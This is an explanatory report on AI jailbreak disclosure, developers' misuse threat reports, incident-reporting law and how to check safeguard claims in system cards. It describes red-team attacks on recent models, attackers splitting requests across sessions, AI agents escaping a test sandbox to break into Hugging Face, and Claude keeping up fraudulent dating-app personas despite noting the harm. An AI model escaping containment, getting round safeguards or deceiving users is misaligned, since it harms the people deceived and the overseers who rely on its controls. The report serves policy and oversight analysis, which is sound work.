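When publication follows a private report, there are 20 harmful uses before the fix and 75 after it, or 95 in total. If nobody publishes, there are only 10 after the fix, or 30 in total. The extra 65 come from people who learn about the jailbreak from the publication and find a variation that still works. If the fix stopped 99% of attempts, publishing would add only 6.5 harmful uses.

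If the fix is complete, a private report leads to fewer harmful uses than immediate publication only if the developer fixes the jailbreak within 37 days. The 29-day delay that Arora and colleagues estimated for software would move the fix from day 5 to day 34, resulting in 68 harmful uses, compared with 75 under immediate publication.

Permanent secrecy can also remove the pressure on the developer to fix the problem. If the developer takes ten days to make the 90% fix either way, never publishing leads to 65 fewer harmful uses than publishing after the fix. But if the developer put off the fix until about day 46 because it faced no deadline, that advantage would disappear. The better choice depends on how complete the fix is and whether secrecy delays it.

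The level of detail matters too. Suppose that after the 90% fix, the researcher publishes only the jailbreak's class, and this raises attempts to four a day instead of 15. The total would then be 40, compared with 30 for permanent secrecy and 95 for publishing the prompt. The figure of four is invented, like the others, but a general description should normally attract fewer attackers than a prompt they can copy.

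The example probably overstates the harm if attackers lose interest after the fix, as they seemed to in the study by Ransbotham and Mitra. If attempts fell from 15 a day back to two after ten days, publishing the prompt after a 90% fix would lead to 43 harmful uses instead of 95. But the figures for private reports are too low if someone leaks the jailbreak. A leak on day 3 would raise the total from 20 to 111 even with a complete fix, unless the developer responded by fixing the flaw sooner.

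The table covers only one company, and warnings to other developers could change the result. Suppose the jailbreak works equally well on a competitor's model, and the competitor first learns of it when the researcher publishes on day 10. If the competitor then takes five days to fix it completely, its model has 95 harmful uses. If nobody ever warns the competitor, there are 120. If the researcher tells both companies at the start and both fix the jailbreak by day 10, each model has 20 harmful uses.

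The sum also leaves out public accountability, which Swire (2001) treated as a separate effect of openness in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of his work on disclosure. If customers learn that a developer took two months to fix a serious jailbreak, the developer may act faster next time. That benefit could last long after the 60 days, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the prompt.

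Finally, the example counts every harmful use equally. A single use by someone capable of making a biological weapon could matter more than 100 attempts to write insulting messages. The more serious the possible harm, the stronger the case for withholding details that might help even a few people cause it.

### Whether attackers use published jailbreaks

Publishing a prompt is dangerous only if people who intend harm find and use it. There is some evidence that such people are interested in jailbreaks, but much less about where they get them. Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some former members expressed a willingness to use chemical or biological weapons, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in hacking.

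These reports are good reason to take deliberate misuse seriously. They don't show that the attackers copied published prompts, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how much the jailbreaks helped the attackers. A group that trains its members may want them to write new prompts, since individual ones can stop working. Explanations of general methods could then help such a group more than any single prompt. Developers can look for copied prompts in their logs, and their threat reports may provide better evidence than outsiders can gather.

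Attackers may not need secret techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that simple public ones were enough to produce universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The finding is about what attackers could do and doesn't show how many have done it.

Attackers can already find the techniques they need to get past the weaker models, so companies have less reason to hide general descriptions of well-known attacks. Leaving the names of these techniques out of a report would make little difference. But companies still have a good reason to withhold a new combination of techniques that works, because publishing it would save attackers the effort of searching for it.

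Publishing a finished jailbreak prompt probably helps people with moderate skill the most. They could carry out an attack with the model's help but don't know how to get past its safeguards. The most capable attackers may find a jailbreak themselves, and people with no relevant knowledge may be unable to use the model's answer. The example's jump from two to 15 attempts a day is more plausible if there are many moderately skilled people.

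### Who decides what to release

The evidence supports publishing a jailbreak's existence, general class and severity once the developer has fixed it, along with how long the fix took. Affected developers need the method and some examples earlier, so that they can test and retrain their safeguards. Outside researchers may also need prompts to check whether a fix works, but they can get these privately. There is rarely a good reason to publish dangerous answers in full. The narrower NDA proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow roughly this much disclosure.

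A developer may not choose to be this open. In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separated a company's security reasons for disclosure from its competitive ones. The two can conflict after a jailbreak has been fixed, because announcing the jailbreak gives attackers very little but may embarrass the company and help its competitors. The NDAs in bounty programmes let the company decide alone whether to disclose it.

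CNAS proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency grade jailbreaks and authorise public disclosure in a way that keeps the security risk low. Officials would not have the same commercial reason as companies to hide a failure. But Swire observed that most military and intelligence experts regard secrecy as essential to security, so an intelligence agency might also withhold more than necessary. A rule requiring basic facts to be published within a fixed period would limit this, while still letting officials keep the prompt private.

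Researchers who distrust the process can publish on their own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher's recent publication of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning to vendors that make legal threats or break their promises. Someone who did the same with a jailbreak would decide alone how much to reveal, and might include the full prompt to prove it worked.

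## Reporting misuse to the public and to governments

A developer that catches someone misusing its model has information that victims, police and other companies may need. Except in rare cases, the law lets the developer choose whether to warn them, publish a report, or ban the user without telling anyone else.

### From a warning to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how its investigators work. Warnings come from automated tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations or public sources. Investigators review the activity to find out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards, and shares what it has learned when it considers this relevant.

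Investigating a single blocked request can uncover wider misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat report for September, describes a grant application that a classifier blocked in May. The application proposed research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. It appeared to come from civilian scientists, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used American servers to hide its users' location, and it used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse.

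Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks, and told governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Someone who loses one account can open another or switch to a different company's model, so a ban works better if other developers hear about it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

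Some investigations start with a tip from outside the company. Anthropic discovered a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The tip also helped Anthropic confirm who was involved, which would have been hard from chat logs alone.

### What the latest threat reports contain

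OpenAI organises its reports around individual operations. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), for example, covers the actor, what they did with and without AI, and the impact. Accounts in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. The institute's website carried copied and misattributed academic work, along with an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign appears to have reached few people.

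Fortune (2026) was able to check some of this. It contacted one listed author, who had not known the website was using her name, and found that other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute insisted it was a legitimate think tank. Fortune could not check whether the ChatGPT accounts came from Russia, because only OpenAI has those records.

In October, OpenAI reported two more influence operations. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. An Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. According to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake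 news campaigns*, OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with the authorities. The company did not disclose how many accounts there were or who was ultimately behind them.

Chat logs record what people ask a model to do, which may differ from what they achieve. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write reports on their successes, but they also asked it to find incidents they could falsely take credit for. OpenAI could not confirm all their claims. It still placed the campaign in the fifth of six categories on a scale of influence, the highest rating it has given so far. It did so because it had evidence that the campaign had led politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

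Anthropic has the same difficulty. It may see people planning a campaign and writing the material, but it cannot see the campaign once it goes live, so it relies on public research and data from other platforms to judge the effect. Using the same kind of scale, it placed the operation in the Central African Republic, which broadcast daily on a local radio station, in the fourth category. It placed a network of about 70 fake news websites in only the second, because the network's articles, of which there were at least 8,913, had drawn little response.

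Anthropic's report is much broader than OpenAI's. It covers seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and weapons development. Anthropic also admits some failures. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because the group split its work across many sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

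Google can see more of what happens to victims. Its reports draw on misuse of its Gemini models, activity in criminal communities, and investigations by its security company Mandiant, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). The November edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), also covers attackers who use other companies' AI tools. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, that edition describes a program that compares software before and after a security update, works out which vulnerability the update fixed, and writes an exploit for it without human help.

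Google publishes some details that defenders can act on. For example, it reported that suspected North Korean hackers changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so that starting it also downloaded a backdoor. Companies can check their programmers' settings for this change. According to am730's *Google威脅情報報告*, a Hong Kong news report, Google disables Gemini accounts it catches being misused and uses the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

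| | OpenAI, October 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Google, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Two influence operations | Seven kinds of misuse | Mainly cyberattacks |
| Actors | Operators in Russia and Iran, not identified further | Criminals, state-linked groups, companies and individuals | Criminals and state-linked groups |
| Main evidence | ChatGPT activity and public traces | Claude activity, public research and partners' data | Gemini activity, Mandiant investigations and criminal communities |
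| Response | Banned accounts and told authorities | Banned accounts, improved safeguards, and told governments and companies in some cases | Disabled accounts and improved safeguards |

### How much misuse there is

Readers can't estimate how common misuse is from these cases. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel ones and that they are not typical. If a report describes ten cases of fraud and two of weapons development, fraud isn't necessarily five times as common.

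The companies publish some totals elsewhere. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, Anthropic publishes the numbers of banned accounts, appeals and requests from law enforcement on its transparency pages. In a separate analysis of cyber misuse, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week for trying to copy its models.

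A count of bans is hard to interpret. It rises when more people misuse a model, but also when the developer gets better at catching them or when one banned person keeps opening new accounts. It leaves out everyone the developer missed.

A developer could estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two ways of finding it. Suppose its classifiers find 100 fraud networks, outside tips lead it to 20, and 10 networks appear on both lists. The classifiers caught half the networks that outsiders reported, so they may have caught half of all networks. That would mean 200 networks in total, 90 of which neither method found. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same careful criminals, but the public would still learn more from it than from a count of bans.

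### The dating apps with 4,700 invented people

Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play the people on them, while claiming that everyone on the apps was human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas that had talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per user.

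The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media. Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more. The studio tracked which users were becoming suspicious and told Claude never to reveal that it was automated.

No jailbreak was necessary, because the instructions looked like an ordinary request for role-play and a single conversation did not reveal the fraud. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, it recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but carried on.

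Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and published technical details that others could use to recognise the network:

| Who might use the report | What they could use | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Ten of the apps' brand names | The names of the remaining apps |
| Network administrators | Web addresses and a server's numerical address | Any addresses the studio adopted later |
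| Apple and Google | The publishers' identities and how the apps evaded review, sent privately | – |
| Other app stores | The brand names and two of the apps' internal package names | The publishers' identities and the details of the evasion |
| AI developers | A description of the scheme, plus private details for those whose models the studio used | The full instructions to Claude, unless Anthropic sent them privately |

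The web addresses will probably go out of date first. Anthropic observed the server in April but did not publish its address until September, and the studio could have replaced it in an afternoon. The description of the scheme should stay useful longer, because other developers can look for accounts that run thousands of romantic personas and forbid them to say they are automated.

Anthropic gave Apple and Google the details that only they could fully use. If it had published how the apps passed review, other fraudsters could have copied the method before the two companies fixed the weakness. But smaller app stores may need the same information. Anthropic also didn't publish what first drew its attention to the network, how long the apps had been running, or how much money users lost. Those facts would help the public judge how well Anthropic's monitoring worked and would be of very little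 use to fraudsters.

### Whether selective publication is concealment

Developers have several legitimate reasons to withhold details from misuse reports. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of laboratories, countries, biological agents and research techniques. It did not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and said that identifying them could put them in danger. Naming the agents and techniques could also help someone repeat the work. Developers also have reason to withhold details while they are still investigating a group, because publication would show the group what the developer knows.

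None of these reasons justifies hiding how long an operation lasted before the developer noticed it, or whether the safeguards failed. Anthropic discloses some safeguard failures. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the task into smaller pieces. The biology classifier barely interfered with two projects on toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to stop beginners from making known weapons.

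Anthropic still chooses what to reveal, and its choices can support its wider aims. The biology cases include people who used zero data retention to hide their activity, and Anthropic concludes, as it had already told business customers in June, that it needs to retain data to detect misuse. In the same report, Anthropic accuses several Chinese competitors of training their models on Claude's answers without permission, and claims to have observed more than 151 million exchanges connected with Alibaba alone. Anthropic may be right about both, but it has a commercial interest in these claims and outsiders can't inspect the logs.

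A true statement can also mislead without its context. Anthropic says that none of its misuse cases involved the Claude Fable or Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy a model. This is limited evidence for their safeguards, because the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months that the report covers. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was unavailable for more than two weeks during the government's suspension. Some investigations of Fable users may also have been unfinished by the end of that period.

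Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* calls AI companies' misuse reports marketing, since they show customers that the company detected an attack and stopped it. It also argues that security teams would be foolish to ignore the reports, because only the companies that run the models can see how attackers use those models. Both points seem right. Selective publication becomes concealment when a developer omits facts mainly to avoid embarrassment, and readers usually can't tell when that has happened.

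### The account that OpenAI did not report

Whether a company warns the police about a user can matter far more than what it publishes about misuse. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company's systems had detected the account while scanning for misuse, including use that might further violence, but that OpenAI did not refer her to the police.

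About a dozen employees had debated whether to do so, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). They decided against it because her activity did not meet the company's threshold, which Seek Your Sounds quotes as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Even in hindsight, an attack eight months away is hard to call imminent, so the rule's wording may have mattered as much as how staff applied it.

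The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted the police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial government said that OpenAI had a previously arranged meeting with its officials the day after the attack and did not mention the shooter's ChatGPT account. The company asked for a police contact the day after the meeting.

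The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. She had another account, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*, which cites the Associated Press. A ban can even leave a developer knowing less about a dangerous person if the developer fails to recognise them when they return.

OpenAI explained its caution about reporting users by saying that a visit from the police can be distressing. Many people who write about violence are angry, ill or working on a novel. In an invented example, a developer bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the users later attack someone. If it reports all 10,000, the police receive the names of 9,995 people who will not attack anyone. A stricter rule might cut this to 200 reports but miss two of the five attackers. Any threshold involves a similar tradeoff between needless reports and missed attackers. Fear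 of being reported may also stop people from telling a chatbot things that could have led them to help.

OpenAI later changed its position. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* reports that a company representative, O'Leary, said OpenAI would now tell the police about an account like the one it had banned. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. He had already called for a national reporting threshold for AI companies, so that the decision to alert the police would not depend on each company's policy.

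Courts may influence that decision before a new law does. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April, and The New York Times (2026) reports that survivors filed 30 more in September. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account. If they win, developers may protect themselves by reporting many more people, including some who pose no danger.

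### What the law requires developers to report

The main AI incident laws were written for accidents and disasters, so they cover little of the misuse described in threat reports. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines as those where an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

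The Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice sets more exact deadlines for the companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute, they have two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must explain what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what caused the incident.

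American states have set narrower triggers for reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the legal research group LawAI (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three define a "critical safety incident" as any of four events: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury; a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage; a loss of control that leads to death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer. Only the last can count before anyone has been harmed.

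| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish the reports |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent warnings go to a suitable authority, such as the police | An annual summary without company names, from 2027 |
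| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | The state, with a new office in its Department of Financial Services as overseer | Annual reports from that office |

A universal jailbreak is not a critical safety incident under the state laws, however dangerous the answers it unlocks, unless it leads to a catastrophe. The dating app fraud would not qualify because it caused no reported deaths or injuries. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not qualify either, because its eight deaths are far below the threshold for a catastrophe and it involved neither stolen model weights nor a loss of control. In Europe, a similar attack might count as a serious incident if investigators found that the chatbot had contributed to it, but the developer's duty to report it would begin only after the deaths.

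### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. No malicious user was involved. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, so it had turned off the classifiers that normally block such work. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, but they escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability.

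Nobody was physically hurt, so the state laws would have required OpenAI to report the breach only if it counted as deception. A breach counts as deception only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. The incident must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

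Arnold and Llerena find room for doubt about each condition. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have been using every available means to finish the task, without trying to hide it. The test was designed to measure hacking skills, and apparently nobody intended it to produce an attack on a real company, so the second condition is arguably met. The third is the hardest to satisfy, because the breach did limited damage, far short of a disaster that could kill dozens of people. Someone could reasonably reply that an AI system that escapes and attacks a stranger's computers does show a higher risk, but a company's lawyers would have plenty of grounds to disagree.

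This is circular because a regulator may need details of an incident to decide whether a model was deceptive, but the developer has to provide them only if it was. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal a security failure or advanced abilities in a dangerous field, even if nobody was harmed.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later, sooner than California's ordinary deadline would have required, so speed was not the main problem. But Arnold and Llerena point out that a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary. It would not have had to explain how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, or how long OpenAI took to notice.

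Some of those details came out in August, when OpenAI published a technical report and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation. OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, and another company could have refused. Arnold and Llerena therefore want regulators to have the power to investigate and to update the reporting rules. They also want agencies to share what they learn, because some state laws restrict this and a state office may lack the expertise to act on a threat to national security.

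Broader reporting duties could backfire, because a company that has to report whatever its safety tests reveal has a reason to test less. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for testing, so that companies can't avoid reports by avoiding tests. For less urgent incidents, they would allow periodic reports, which could be combined, with company names removed. That would make reporting easier for companies but make it harder for customers to find out which developer had the problem.

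### Promises to warn governments

The Future of Life Institute compared eight AI developers in late 2025 and found few promises to tell governments more than the law requires. Anthropic said in its policy at the time that it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with governments if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no similar commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

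Both promises depended on how dangerous a model was, so neither clearly covered a new jailbreak or a suspicious user. Google's wording also let the company decide when sharing would be helpful. A government that relied on these promises could learn that a model could help with a weapon without learning that somebody had tried to use it for one.

China's rules come closer to covering misuse itself. Regulations from 2023 require companies that offer AI services to the public to remove unlawful content, and to report both the content and users who misuse the service to the authorities. Western governments often get this information only if a company volunteers it. But unlawful content in China includes banned political speech, so the same duty can expose dissidents as well as criminals.

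## Checking what a company says about its safeguards

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document about the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Most people see only a sentence from it, such as "testers found no universal jailbreak". That sentence can be true and still leave out most of what a journalist, customer or regulator needs to know.

### Seven questions to ask

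| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many attempts did testers make, and over how many hours? | Finding nothing in a short test proves little, and even a long one only limits how common successful attacks can be |
| Who were the testers? | Skill and access vary, and a company's own staff have an interest in the result |
| Which version did they attack? | It may have been an older version, a different model, or the model without its classifiers |
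| What counted as success? | Under a strict definition, a dangerous partial success counts as a failure |
| How many attacks succeeded, including partial ones? | "No universal jailbreak" leaves room for any number of narrow ones |
| How long did each fix take? | Attackers could use the jailbreak in the meantime |
| What did the company forbid testers to say? | A tester under an NDA may be unable to correct a misleading claim |

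A company needs to report both the number of attempts and the hours spent, because a program can make thousands of near-identical attempts in an hour, while an expert may spend a week on one. An attacker could not learn how to get past the safeguards from any of the company's answers.

If the company won't answer, a journalist can ask the testers. A large customer can make the answers a condition of its contract, and a regulator with the necessary powers can demand the test records.

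### Thousands of hours on Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the day the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said testers had attacked its safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" without finding a universal jailbreak. It listed the testers as the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and its own teams. Quartz (2026) repeated the claim but left Anthropic's own teams off the list, which made the testing sound entirely independent.

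Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes these tests of the cyber safeguards:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, which partly worked on agent tasks |
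| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About ten days on two methods | A working Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single requests answered |
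| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

The hours listed in the card add up to just over 1,000, plus about 12 days of work by AISI and Trajectory Labs. The total could still be in the thousands, because the card doesn't give the size of those two teams or how many hours Anthropic's staff worked. But readers can't tell how much of the testing was independent. The US government isn't named among these testers, though it could be the unnamed partner.

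Most of the counted attempts were not on Fable 5. Tests of similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 are still relevant, because Anthropic's claim was about Fable's safeguards. But the two sets of safeguards were not identical, because the part that reads a model's internal activity has to be trained separately for each model. Anthropic also acknowledges that bounty participants could not run highly automated attacks or go back a step after being blocked. A real attacker could go back, and so could Anthropic's own automated attacker.

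### How both statements about Fable 5 can be true

The card supports CNAS's account that AISI jailbroke Fable 5 within hours and then extended the attack, but describes a more limited success. AISI's first jailbreak got the model to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one.

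Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak in the card as one that unlocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". The company's test tasks included writing ransomware and breaking into a target system, and some required long interactions. A method that gets the model to answer questions but can't reliably get it to finish such tasks doesn't meet that definition, so Anthropic could truthfully report AISI's success and still say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

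Another company might have described the same result differently. OpenAI calls a jailbreak "universal" if it works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. AISI's jailbreak for single questions might qualify if it worked on enough of them, but the card doesn't give the number.

AISI was still testing when Fable 5 came out, and was modifying its attack so that it might work on complete tasks, so "no universal jailbreak yet" was an interim result. On 30 June, Anthropic repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and said experts were still looking, but it did not say whether AISI's modified attack had worked.

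Anthropic had also set a standard in the card, saying it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions. Whether the safeguards fell short depends on whether the reader worries more about single answers or about the model running a whole attack.

The unnamed partner tested Fable 5 with 30 jailbreaks that were already public, while AISI developed a new one. Fable 5 answered none of the partner's harmful single requests, a much better result than in AISI's test. However, a test with public jailbreaks measures protection against people who copy attacks, and may greatly overstate protection against people who invent them.

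Anthropic went further on 12 June, saying the tests showed that Fable's safeguards were "substantially more effective" than those of any earlier model. AISI had warned in the card that the time it needed did not measure Fable's relative robustness and was not directly comparable with its tests of other models. The best published evidence for the comparison comes from Anthropic's automated attacker, which completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5, all Anthropic models. The unnamed partner also found Fable 5 the most robust model it had tested, but the only others the card names are Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

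The card has little on the last two questions. Anthropic promises to "move quickly" if a universal jailbreak becomes public, but it sets no deadline and gives no repair times for the narrow jailbreaks that testers had already found. It also doesn't say what the testers may publish themselves. The card does include AISI's findings in AISI's own words, with the warnings, which makes them more useful than a company's summary.

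### Disputed jailbreaks and changes of wording

Companies and outsiders may also disagree about whether something is a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. To judge such a dispute, a reader needs to know what the model produced and whether the safeguards should have blocked it.

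Anthropic later listed what its cyber classifiers should always block: ransomware, other malware and the theft of data. The classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no malware. Anthropic also doesn't count it as a security failure if someone gets the model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. A person who got Fable 5 to help with a scam that involved no malware would have shown that the model could do harm, but would not have disproved Anthropic's claim about cyberattacks.

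It also helps to compare the wording used for successive models. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", which is a different claim from having found no universal jailbreak. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores lower if it is kept secret, so a universal one could fall below the critical level. If the card uses that scale, the new claim could be true even if Anthropic had found a universal jailbreak.

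### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives less detail about testing by people. Its safeguards section summarises an internal report that OpenAI keeps private because some details could help attackers. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards released since then for other models, including GPT-6 Cyber. Astra's results don't automatically apply to those models.

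Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI doesn't name them or say how many hours they spent or how many attempts they made. They had an advantage over ordinary users because OpenAI's system showed them which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that "met these criteria".

To meet the criteria, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid without making the model much worse at the task. For cyberattacks, OpenAI checked this with ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI doesn't say how well a jailbroken model had to perform, so the testers may have found weaker jailbreaks that it didn't count. A jailbreak that helped with ransomware but not with browser exploits might also have scored badly.

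OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that made Astra help with exploit development. OpenAI says it introduced mitigations, but does not say how many jailbreaks it found, how widely they worked or how long the fixes took. Quoting only the four organisations' result would give the false impression that nobody had got past the safeguards.

The card gives an estimate of 200,000 hours of computing for part of the automated search. This is less than the 700,000 hours OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6, but it doesn't show that OpenAI searched less. The estimate leaves out the computing the attacking programs used, and OpenAI says those programs had become more efficient. Computing hours also can't be compared with the hours people spent on Fable 5.

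The card's section on jailbreak testing includes no results from any government body, not even AISI, which had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. AISI may not have tested Astra's safeguards, it may not have finished in time, or OpenAI may have left out the results. A journalist could ask both organisations which it was.

OpenAI publishes detailed scores for Astra without its classifiers. On one set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. On cyber prompts, the figures were 91.5% and 59%. But OpenAI built the test from prompts designed to get past earlier models, which puts Sol at a disadvantage. Astra may well be much harder to jailbreak, but the test exaggerates the difference.

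The non-profit SecureBio tested Astra's safeguards with its own biology questions. The safeguards blocked 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should block, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%. In OpenAI's own test of severe biology requests, the model responded safely 99.8% of the time. The two tests used different questions and standards, so neither result disproves the other, but a company that advertised only the 99.8% would make its safeguards look much stronger than they did in SecureBio's test.

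### Four outside audits

Several organisations compare what companies disclose, so readers don't have to go through every system card. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers. The institute collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

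For risk assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI, which the index calls xAI, a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all failed. The experts considered six things:

- tests for dangerous abilities
- how hard the company tried to bring those abilities out
- trials of how much a model helps people cause harm
- independent review of the company's tests
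- outside testing before release
- bug bounties

These grades mostly reflect how well a company looks for danger, so they don't show how hard its models are to jailbreak. They also use evidence only up to 3 June, six days before Fable 5 came out and three months before Astra.

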